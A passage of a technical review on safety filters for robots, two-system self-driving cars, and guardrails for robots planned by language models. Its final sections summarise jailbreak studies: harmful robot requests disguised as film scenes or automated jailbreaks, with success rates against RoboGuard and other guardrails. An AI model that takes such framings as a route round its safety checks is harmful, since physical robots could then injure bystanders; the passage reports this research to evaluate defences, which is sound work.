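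It is less clear whether the relaxation is safe. Van Dolderen proves that the robot stays safe if the error bound is correct and the filter uses the 100th percentile, which ignores nothing. At lower percentiles, the filter discards the places where the barrier condition changes fastest, and the proof no longer applies. In most of the tests that varied the supervisor's settings, the average percentile was between about 91 and 95, so the robot spent part of each run without the guarantee. The lower speed limit helps, because a slower robot has a smaller M and more time to react, but the thesis does not calculate how slow the robot must be to make up for the discarded values. The supervisor still cannot go below the lowest level, and it never relaxes the error bound.

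The trigger is also a poor guide to safety, because a margin can stop the robot from making progress without being too large. A robot in front of a gap that really is too narrow meets the trigger's conditions just as an overly cautious one does. With a learned planner, the robot might even start standing still near obstacles because this reduces the margin.

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the filter keeps a large margin that is known to be safe until it has collected enough data to show that a smaller one holds the probability of violating the barrier condition below a set limit. The data also have to reflect how the robot moves under the filter itself. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a margin measured under one controller is unsafe under the filter that uses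 it, because the filter makes the robot move differently and so changes the errors the margin has to cover.

CALM-CBF nevertheless comes closer to negotiation than Albus's value judgment or the Moral Compass. When the planner fails to make progress, the filter reduces the safety margin and lowers the speed, much like the robot that squeezes past the pipes at a crawl. The planner sends no messages, so it cannot misreport its position, but it also cannot compare the slow passage with a detour. Relaxing the margin does not always work either, since the robot got stuck again with 1.5 times as much sensor noise.

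### Training the planner through the filter

A learned planner can adapt to the safety filter during training, before it is deployed. Oh and colleagues treated the filter as part of the environment in which the planner learns. If the planner requests an unsafe action, the filter replaces it, and the planner receives the reward for what the robot actually did. Repeatedly requesting unsafe actions therefore earns little, so training discourages it.

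Planning with a safety filter in place provably does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes only actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. The best safe planner would never trigger such a filter, so the filter leaves its behaviour unchanged. An unsafe planner gains nothing from its unsafe actions, because the filter blocks them. The best planner with the filter is therefore as good as the best safe planner without it.

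Oh and colleagues tested this on two simulated driving tasks. A predictive filter, which accepted an action only if a learned fallback could then stop the car, allowed no violations during training. A learned reachability filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that used no filter. In both cases, the final planners performed at least as well as those trained without a filter.

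Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, extended the idea to a humanoid robot, for which no one can write down an exact model or barrier function. In FAITH, one neural network learns to predict Q(s, a), the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as it can. A value of zero or less means that the action is safe. A second network, the filter, learns to turn the planner's action a_plan into an action a that minimises

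‖a − a_plan‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a small safety margin and λ is the weight on harm. If a safe action exists, the filter should choose the one nearest to the planner's. If none exists, a normal barrier filter has no solution, but this one still looks for the least harmful action. Suppose the planner's own action would cause a harm of 0.3, another would cause 0.1 but has a squared difference of 1, and δ is negligible. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.3 and 1.1, so the filter leaves the planner's action alone. With λ = 100, they are 30 and 11, and it switches to the less harmful action.

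In FAITH, the planner trains through this filter and receives only the task reward, with no penalty for unsafe requests, so it learns to avoid interventions only when they slow down its task. Krasowski and colleagues had earlier found that penalizing each intervention improved performance on their two test problems.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a simple problem in which a moving point earns the most reward outside its safe zone. FAITH stayed safe from every start where safety was possible, and it scored almost as well as the mathematically best controller. On a simulated car task, it was also safe in every test, with an average score of 19.2. When the researchers trained the planner without the filter and added the filter only afterwards, the average score fell to 9.0 and only 98.4 per cent of runs were safe.

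The humanoid was a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of an area that stood for a person. In one task it walked at a given speed. In the other, it also received a push at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a simple moving point, over 4,096 runs of each task:

| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: score | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: score |
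|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simple barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

When the robot was walking, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered score and failed in about two runs. The barrier filter with α = 1 scored the same but failed in about 12. After a push, FAITH was only slightly safer than the most cautious barrier filter and scored much lower, because it sometimes let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the person. The researchers did not count a fall as unsafe. That makes sense if the only concern is the person in the marked area, but their measure of harm leaves out how hard the robot hits anything and how badly it might injure someone.

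The controller also ran on a real G1. The robot recovered its balance after a light push, and after a strong one it fell away from boxes that stood in for a person. These were demonstrations, with no failure rates reported.

FAITH has no formal guarantee, because its filter is learned and therefore imperfect. It also depends on λ, which sets how heavily predicted harm counts relative to changes to the planner's command. The safety weight in the Lancaster excavator had a similar role. On the moving-point problem, halving the maximum λ made almost no difference, but reducing it to a quarter lowered the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 per cent.

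The planner and filter adjust to each other only during training. Once the robot is at work, the planner proposes actions and the filter corrects them, but neither adapts further. The researchers found that a new planner could learn to work with an existing FAITH filter and perform about as well, so engineers might not need to retrain the filter for every new task.

### What the planner adds and what the filter adds

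When a planner and a filter work well together, it is hard to tell which is responsible for the result. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, ran tests that help separate their effects. They studied robots that make a safe-looking move into a passage just before a moving obstacle closes it. A filter that checks only the immediate surroundings will not intervene until the robot is inside, and by then it may be too late.

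Their planner considers several ways each obstacle might move, such as standing still, speeding up or giving way. It gives more weight to those that fit recent observations and uses them to simulate many possible futures. It scores each available speed and direction by the average progress across these futures, minus a penalty for the average risk in the worst ones.

Suppose one command has a risk of 0.1 in nine futures and 1.0 in the tenth, while another has a risk of 0.2 in all ten. The average risk is 0.19 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so a planner that used averages would slightly prefer the first. Over each command's worst two futures, the average risks are 0.55 and 0.20, so the second is clearly better by that measure.

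The chosen command then passes through a fixed filter, which checks clearance over a short distance ahead. Han and Zhu removed or replaced one part at a time and ran each version 60 times in simulated bottlenecks:

| Version | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner with filter | 100% | 0% |
| Same, but without updating its predictions | 100% | 0% |
| Same filter, planner uses average risk | 98.3% | 1.7% |
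| Planner uses worst futures, no filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |
| Standard short-range planner with barrier constraints | 3.3% | 91.7% |

Removing the filter was by far the most damaging change. Using average risk instead of the worst futures led to one more failure in 60 runs. That difference is too small to show that the emphasis on worst cases matters, although Han and Zhu call it central to their results. Simulating several futures probably matters, since the short-range planner with barrier constraints nearly always crashed. But that planner differed in other ways too, and the table does not include a test of RCSP's filter with an ordinary planner.

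In a separate experiment that comes close to filling this gap, Han and Zhu added only their filter to Nav2, the open-source navigation package, in another simulator with moving obstacles. The best of Nav2's own planners reached the goal in 53.3 per cent of runs without the filter and 96.7 per cent with it. So the filter can provide most of the benefit even with a planner that was not designed for it. However, this filter uses some information about the task as well as enforcing safety. It chooses among a fixed set of commands by weighing progress and clearance as well as closeness to the planner's request, so it is less likely to stall than a filter that only makes the smallest change to that request.

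The advantage did not carry over to DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots among moving obstacles. By the official measure, two established planners, DWA and TEB, succeeded in 96.7 and 93.3 per cent of runs, against 80 per cent for the full RCSP system. But when success meant ending within 45 centimetres of the goal, RCSP scored 100 per cent and the other two 30 per cent or less. RCSP is also slow, taking over half a second to choose each command in the bottleneck tests. In that time, a trolley moving at 1 metre per second would travel more than 50 centimetres towards the gap.

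## Cars that carry two driving systems

A safety filter can correct a planner's commands, but it cannot drive to a destination by itself. Some carmakers install two complete driving systems. One is an end-to-end neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path, or trajectory. The other is a conventional modular system, in which separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path around them. Both run all the time, and another component selects which trajectory the car follows.

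### Why the conventional system stays

End-to-end systems can drive smoothly because they learn from human drivers, but it is hard to show that they are safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that the public evidence for them is mostly benchmark results, and that practical versions will probably need run-time checks on the learned planner.

A network that imitates people also learns their bad habits. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave the example of a stop sign. Most drivers slow down without stopping completely, so a network trained to predict what a human would do learns to roll through. Shashua is chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which sells competing technology, but the problem applies to any system that learns by imitation.

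In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026), Saito, Hagura and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping a modular system. Their employers, Sony Honda Mobility and Honda, divide the work among many teams and suppliers, and new regulations are easiest to meet by adding a module. The car safety standard ISO 26262 also relies on engineers being able to verify each component against its own requirements. Saito and colleagues see carrying two driving systems as a transition to a single end-to-end model, whereas NVIDIA presents it as a safety feature.

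### NVIDIA's evaluator

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States includes two systems, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described in a January 2026 keynote transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). The first is an end-to-end system based on Alpamayo, a model that also gives reasons for its actions. According to The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026), the full model serves as a "teacher" in the cloud, and smaller versions are to run in the car. Huang said of this system that "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe". NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building a second, conventional system whose decisions engineers can trace.

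A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two systems. By Huang's account, it lets Alpamayo drive when it is very confident that Alpamayo can do so safely, and otherwise returns control to the conventional system. Huang did not explain whether that confidence is based on the driving model's estimate of itself or on a separate estimate.

A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) suggests that the evaluator has other inputs. Its diagram includes the end-to-end model, the modular system, "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", and ends in either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". This implies that the system looks for unfamiliar situations and checks the plan itself, although the diagram does not name the evaluator. In its safety report, NVIDIA recommends measuring uncertainty and describes research on predicting which anomalies could be dangerous and which the car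 can ignore. Using this research would bring the evaluator closer to estimating risk, but the report does not connect the two.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) gives a different account of the rule. Citing NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq, it reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned system's. The two rules can give different results. Suppose the learned system is 90 per cent confident in a plan to overtake a cyclist, while the conventional system plans to wait behind. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, the car would overtake, but if it compared the safety of the two paths, it might wait. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an outside survey, repeats the confidence-threshold account without testing it.

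NVIDIA does not disclose in these documents how the evaluator calculates confidence, what threshold it uses, how long confidence must stay low before it switches, or how often it switched in tests. Self Driving Cars 360's *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, a repost of an NVIDIA article from June 2026, describes another layer of protection that includes rule-based functions with their own perception and automatic emergency braking. These might stop the car even if the evaluator chose badly, but the article does not explain how they interact with the evaluator.

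Little road evidence is available to fill these gaps. Huang expected the car on US roads in the first quarter of 2026, but Mercedes-Benz now plans to offer the system in the United States and Germany in the first half of 2027. Mercedes already sells a version in China, but heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* reports that it works with the software company Momenta there, so the Chinese cars provide no evidence about NVIDIA's evaluator.

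Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System* describes a journalist's ride through San Francisco that went well. The car moved over when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, but the journalist could not tell from this which system was driving. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani points to the CLA's top Euro NCAP safety award for 2025. That award covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, but not the choice between driving systems. All public information about the evaluator comes from NVIDIA's descriptions or reports based on them.

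NVIDIA classes the CLA's system as level 2, so a human driver must supervise it and can correct a bad choice. Cars without a driver will lack this protection. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a car that also runs both systems in parallel and is intended for future robotaxis. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that BYD, Hyundai, Nissan and Geely would use its robotaxi-ready platform, but did not explain how their cars would choose between driving systems.

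### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye has explained its rule for choosing in more detail, starting with a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) and must decide whether to brake. In a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), Shashua pointed out that braking whenever any of the three sensors calls for it makes unnecessary braking three times as frequent. A majority vote avoids this, because one faulty sensor cannot outvote the other two.

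Voting works for a yes-or-no decision, but three systems that estimate the shape of a lane may give three different curves, so no curve has a majority. Averaging doesn't solve this, because if one plan passes a stopped lorry on the left and another passes it on the right, the averaged path would hit the lorry.

Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different jobs:

- The primary proposes a trajectory.
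- The guardian judges whether that trajectory is valid, but does not propose one.
- The fallback produces its own trajectory, which the car follows if the guardian rejects the primary's.

The guardian can veto the primary's plan without the car having to stop. The primary cannot revise its plan or respond to the guardian before the fallback takes over.

Mobileye also gives end-to-end learning a smaller role than NVIDIA does. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's network can output driving commands directly, but they regard this output as a redundant component that fails relatively often.

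The benefit of the design depends on how rarely two parts fail together. Suppose each part has a probability ε of failing in any given hour, and the failures are independent. The car follows a wrong trajectory in three cases:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
2. The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects it, but the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
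3. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

The combined system's probability of failure is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three. In Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's example, each component fails once in 1,000 hours, so the combined system would fail about three times in a million hours, or once in 330,000 hours. This simple calculation counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous.

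Independence also makes the system easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated that showing a failure rate of one per billion hours through test drives alone would take about a billion hours. But if two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, they fail together only about once in a billion hours, so engineers could test each one separately against the 32,000-hour target. The argument needs only approximate independence, so joint failures may be somewhat more frequent than calculated.

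Mobileye separates its perception by sensor to make failures more independent. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one channel uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against feeding all the sensors into one network, because training tends to settle on whichever sensor is easiest to learn from. In their simplified mathematical example, the single network's error stays at ε for a long time, while a majority vote among separately trained systems brings the error down to the order of ε².

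### What shared faults do to the calculation

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) gives a formula for two systems whose failures are correlated:

p_both ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the probability that each system fails, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the results are:

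| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail in an hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.000101 | 9,900 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.000501 | 2,000 hours |

A correlation of only 0.01 between the failures of two parts makes them fail together 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Mobileye's design has three pairs of parts that can fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 in each pair, the design could fail as often as once in 3,300 hours, which is still about a third as often as the primary system alone.

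Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving each system. Making both systems ten times as reliable cuts joint failures by a factor of 100 if the systems fail independently, but only by a factor of about 10 if the correlation between their failures is 0.1.

In Sony Honda's design, the two driving systems can make the same mistake because the end-to-end path starts from features that the modular system's perception network extracts from the cameras, lidar and radar. If those features omit a pedestrian, both trajectories may pass through the pedestrian's position, and comparing them will reveal no disagreement.

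Separate sensors make it less likely that both channels fail together, but thick fog can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time. Mobileye calculates the probability that both channels miss an object by multiplying their individual probabilities, which assumes that the misses are independent. It also uses a detailed crowdsourced map, and if both channels relied on an outdated part of it, both could put the lane in the wrong place. Two networks trained on the same recordings may also fail in the same rare situations. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a backup perception path that uses no AI, so that it can still work in scenes missing from the training data.

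Kani describes redundancy across the CLA's sensing, planning and execution, but NVIDIA has not published which sensors and perception software each system uses, or how often both fail together. The two systems may also share a chip, in which case a fault in it could disable both and leave the driver to take over. Huang spoke of two Orin processors, while RoboHorizon reports that both systems run on one. Mercedes-Benz gives the car's computing power as up to 254 trillion operations per second, which matches the figure for a single Orin in NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report*.

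*The Safety Shell* (2023) uses simulations to compare several ways of choosing between driving channels. Collisions increased in the two-channel designs when the same kind of fault affected both channels' world models. Adding a third channel helped the car continue driving, even though that channel had its own limitations.

### The moment of handover

Switching between two driving systems can cause an accident even when both work. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the handover logic can fail in its own ways and that research on safety algorithms rarely covers these failures.

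The modular and end-to-end systems can disagree sharply. In a recording from Saito and colleagues' test car, the modular trajectory went straight while the end-to-end trajectory slowed and turned right. The car normally follows the end-to-end trajectory and uses the modular one to check that it stays on the route and obeys traffic rules.

To compare the trajectories fairly, the computer must base both on images taken at the same moment. At 100 kilometres per hour, plans made from images taken 100 milliseconds apart would start 2.8 metres apart. Saito and colleagues solved this by labelling the data at every stage with the time the camera took the image. On average, the planner's output was ready 296 milliseconds after that time, within their limit of 350. They measured only timing, and do not report how often the car switched systems or whether it chose correctly.

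The fallback also has to start from whatever situation the other system has created, so the switch must come early enough for it to respond, as in any takeover. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 16 metres to stop. If the switch comes 12 metres from a stationary vehicle, the fallback cannot stop in time.

An evaluator with a single threshold might also cause the rapid switching that the ASTM standard warns against. If it requires 80 per cent confidence and the value wavers between 79 and 81, it could change systems at every update. Engineers could require 90 per cent confidence for several seconds before returning control to the learned system, but the car would then spend more time under the fallback. NVIDIA has not disclosed how its evaluator deals with this.

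*ROSE-Drive* (2026) can split control during a handover, with its driving model supplying the steering and another controller supplying the speed. A single task remains responsible for the manoeuvre throughout. Two commands that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. A bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared at 30 kilometres per hour, but 9.6 at 50, which is about the limit of a normal tyre's grip on a dry road. *ROSE-Drive* therefore passes the combined command through a safety filter.

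### A learned system that is confident and wrong

An evaluator that relies on the learned system's own confidence will miss the errors that system makes confidently. At the stop sign, a network might assign a 95 per cent probability to rolling through because most drivers do. This is an accurate prediction of human behaviour, but it does not mean that rolling through is legal or safe.

When the learned system makes a dangerous mistake with high confidence, the primary and the guardian, in Mobileye's terms, have failed together. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and is highly confident in a fifth of those mistakes. The evaluator would miss one dangerous mistake every 5,000 hours, and even a perfect fallback would not help because it would never get control. Calibrating the confidence to match how often the system is right would help only if "right" meant driving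 safely rather than closely matching human drivers.

A check on the trajectory can catch some of these mistakes, even when the learned system is confident. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes such a design from Lyft, in which a rule-based layer replaces any trajectory from the learned planner that fails a check. In simulation, trajectories most often failed because they went off the drivable surface, hit the predicted path of another road user, left an infeasible gap to other traffic, required impossibly abrupt steering or hit a stationary obstacle.

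With this layer switched on, simulated collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92 per cent, so the added safety did not come from constant emergency stops. But the car drove more cautiously, and cases of overly passive behaviour rose by 29.5 per cent.

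## Guardrails for robots planned by language models

The rule-based layer in Lyft's car checked for problems such as a collision course or an impossibly abrupt turn. A household robot can avoid these problems and still cause harm because it has misunderstood its owner or is carrying something hot. This matters more now that many robots use a large language model as their task planner, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. The model turns a request such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of skills the robot already has, like driving to a place or grabbing an object. To stop bad plans, engineers add a guardrail, a safety module that accepts, changes or rejects the model's proposals.

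### Harm that depends on meaning

A conventional planner usually receives its goal as coordinates, but a language model has to work out the goal from words. "Go to the chair" is ambiguous in a home with several chairs. If the home has no piano, a model told to "go to the piano" may send the robot to another object.

Even a clear request can be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with distance. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to water a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. Watering the plant could cause an electrical accident, while moving the power strip out of the way is safe. A rule setting a minimum distance from the power strip would be more likely to block the safe action than the dangerous one, because the robot has to come closer to move the strip than to water the plant.

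Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on problems of this kind. In one, the robot hears "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot could complete the task by putting the knife on the table or in a drawer, but the child could reach it on the table. A filter that looks for harmful wording would not flag the request. The models received the relevant facts, such as the child being near the table, but had to infer the danger. A program then checked each plan against hidden danger conditions, so the results did not depend on another model's judgment.

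The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to find a workable plan on only 0.4 per cent of the 1,044 hardest tasks, but its plans were dangerous on about 28 per cent. Across all the models, a simple product closely matched the results:

share of tasks completed safely ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

Safety awareness is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they would work. Among 18 open models, planning ability ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent and rose steeply with model size, while safety awareness stayed between 38 and 57 per cent. If a model plans successfully half the time and avoids danger half the time, it completes 25 per cent of tasks safely and another 25 per cent dangerously. If a larger version always plans successfully but still avoids danger only half the time, both figures double to 50 per cent.

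### Two gates outside the model

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that a robot planned by a language model needs safety modules outside the model at several points. It proposes a guardrail with a monitoring layer that assesses risk in the robot's perception, plans and motor commands. This layer might compare the camera's data with a second sensor's, ask another model to criticise the plan, and measure how close a command would bring the robot to an obstacle.

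The monitoring layer passes its findings to two gates. The decision gate checks the whole plan, and can block it and request a new one or ask the user what they meant. The action gate is a safety filter on the motor commands. The robot needs both because a filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

The paper illustrates how the gates could work together using the example of a robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring layer draws a keep-out zone around the child, with a radius of 1 metre because of the heat, rather than the 0.3 metres it would use for an ordinary collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it outside this zone. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away, whereas a fixed rule against hot objects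 near children would make the decision gate reject the plan and the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. If the action gate reports that it cannot keep the distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person.

The two gates in this example are safety modules that exchange information with each other. The planner takes no part in the exchange and still cannot change what they require. The example is only an illustration, and nobody tested it on a robot.

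### Could training replace the guardrail?

Some researchers would rather train the model itself to plan safely. A model with good judgement would choose the drawer for the knife and would not need a second module to reassess the situation. Tests by Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Three proprietary reasoning models had a safety awareness of 71 to 81 per cent, well above the rest, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that training methods were the decisive factor. The tests used models available in November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

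*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* accepts that training improves typical behaviour, but objects mainly that it does nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contains few examples of catastrophic accidents, the situations that matter most. Attackers can get around the training too. Engineers can test and update a separate safety module without retraining the planner.

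Choi and colleagues add a practical reason for separating the two jobs. Planners that must both complete the task and detect hazards tend either to miss hazards or to flag too many. Their guardrail is a small vision-language model that takes an image and one proposed action, then gives the planner a written explanation of any danger.

Better training and guardrails are compatible, and the evidence favours using both. Even the safest model in Zhang and colleagues' tests produced a dangerous plan for nearly one in five of the tasks it could complete. Better training would still reduce the number of plans the guardrail has to reject.

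### Scoring a request before planning

A guardrail can also act before there is a plan. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, check whether the robot can match the words of a request to real objects and places, which researchers call grounding. A language model reads the request and a summary of the robot's map, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

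- Ambiguity, s_a, is high if the request could refer to several things.
- Hallucination, s_h, is high if the request mentions something that is not on the map.
- Semantic conflict, s_c, is high if the request contradicts the map, for example by placing the refrigerator in a bedroom.

The overall risk is a weighted sum:

R = 0.30 s_a + 0.40 s_h + 0.30 s_c

The scores come from a language model, but a fixed set of rules makes the decision. The system applies the first rule that fits:

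1. Reject the request if s_h is above 0.80 or s_c is above 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if s_a is above 0.40.
3. Execute the request if R is 0.30 or less.
4. Ask for clarification if R is between 0.30 and 0.70.
5. Reject the request if R is above 0.70.

Suppose the owner of a flat with several chairs says "Go to the chair", and the model scores the request 0.8 for ambiguity and 0 for the rest. R is only 0.24, so rule 3 alone would let the robot pick a chair. But rule 2 comes first, so the system returns a question and an empty plan. If the owner then says "Go to the chair in the office", the model scores this as a new request. With an ambiguity of 0.1, R falls to 0.03, so the planner looks up everything in the office and every chair in the flat, and sends the robot to the one object on both lists.

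The system asks its clarifying question before the planner has proposed anything, so the exchange is not a negotiation. The owner's answer changes the request but not the thresholds. The published procedure ends with the question and has no step for combining a short reply, such as "the office one", with the original request.

The thresholds also mean that Rule 5 can never apply, because any request that passes the first two rules has an R of at most 0.695. A more serious problem is that one high score may not raise the sum enough to stop a request. If the model gives "Go to the piano" a hallucination score of 0.75 and 0 for the rest, R is exactly 0.30 and the request goes ahead. The planner may still refuse when it cannot find a piano on the map.

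"Risk" in this framework means the risk of misunderstanding. The scores do not measure how badly someone could get hurt, so a clear request to put a knife on a table beside a child could score 0 on all three.

### Better questions, more refusals

Sobczak and colleagues tested the framework on 206 requests in one simulated flat. They compared it with a plain language-model planner and with one that could look up objects and distances on the map. All three used GPT-5.4-mini. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct decisions:

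| Type of request | Correct decision | Plain planner | Planner with map tools | Risk-aware framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (95) | Execute | 90 | 82 | 75 |
| Ambiguous (41) | Clarify | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Refers to something absent (40) | Reject | 27 | 37 | 33 |
| Contradicts the map (30) | Reject | 26 | 26 | 29 |
| All (206) | | 175 | 169 | 173 |

The framework was the best at recognising ambiguous and contradictory requests, but it failed to execute 20 of the 95 valid ones, four times as many as the plain planner. Overall, the plain planner made slightly more correct decisions. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for the robot to visit the wrong chair than for the user to answer an unnecessary question, which the test does not measure.

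Sobczak and colleagues attribute the framework's weaker planning to this caution, but caution explains only part of it. Of the 61 valid requests with more than one stop, the framework planned the right sequence for 26, while the planner with map tools got 40 right. Caution can explain the 17 requests that the framework did not execute, but not the 18 that it executed with a wrong plan.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to the scene

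Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, check the plan instead of the request. Their guardrail, RoboGuard, starts with general rules from an engineer. In the main tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard applies them in three steps:

1. A language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. It reasons about what each rule means in this scene and writes the result as constraints in temporal logic, the notation that the Safe-ROS researchers used for their stopping rule. For example, G(!goto(construction_area_1)) means "never go to construction area 1".
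2. A conventional program combines the constraints into a state machine that tracks whether a sequence of actions is still allowed.
3. The program runs the plan through this state machine. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the robot can carry it out.

A constraint can also cover the order of actions. To stop the robot from blocking an emergency exit, the model can require that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it eventually leaves, which still allows it to drive through the door.

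RoboGuard updates its constraints as the map changes. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them.

Attackers often try to "jailbreak" a language model, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. RoboGuard's first step is harder to jailbreak because its language model never sees the user's request.

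### What happens to a rejected plan

Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as producing a safe plan that follows the original as closely as possible, but their printed algorithm returns the original plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the safety constraints. It does not remove the dangerous step and keep the others, so something else has to build a new plan from the constraints. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies RoboGuard as a guardrail that reports violations to the planner so that it can try again.

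In either case, only the plan changes. The planner cannot get a constraint relaxed by giving a reason to enter an area. Like Arkin's ethical governor, RoboGuard can veto a plan and report the reasons, which makes replanning easier.

### How well RoboGuard blocks attacks

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, such as hiding to watch someone or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They ran each one in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack:

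| Attack | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as a film scene | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak that can see RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner's own training stopped nearly all the direct requests but few of the jailbreaks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 automated jailbreaks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. By the calculation used earlier for trench crossings, 35 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 8 per cent.

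RoboGuard did not interfere with any of the safe tasks. These were simple requests, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle useful jobs that come close to violating a constraint.

The program in steps 2 and 3 provably enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the failures came from the language model in step 1. That model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

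Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) also traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a wrong constraint. In one case, a user asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven *off*, so the dangerous plan passed and a plan to switch off the oven would have been rejected. A formal proof that the program enforces its constraints does not show that the constraints are correct.

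Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails in a simulated home. Attacks caused actual harm in 47.7 per cent of trials without a guardrail and 23.9 per cent with RoboGuard. But RoboGuard intervened in only about 18 per cent of trials, too few to account for the whole fall of 24 percentage points, so something else in the set-up must have contributed. Giving guardrails camera images as well as text made them worse. EMBGuard's check on incoming requests let through 33 per cent of attacks with text alone and 64 per cent when images were added.

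### Keeping the safe part of a request

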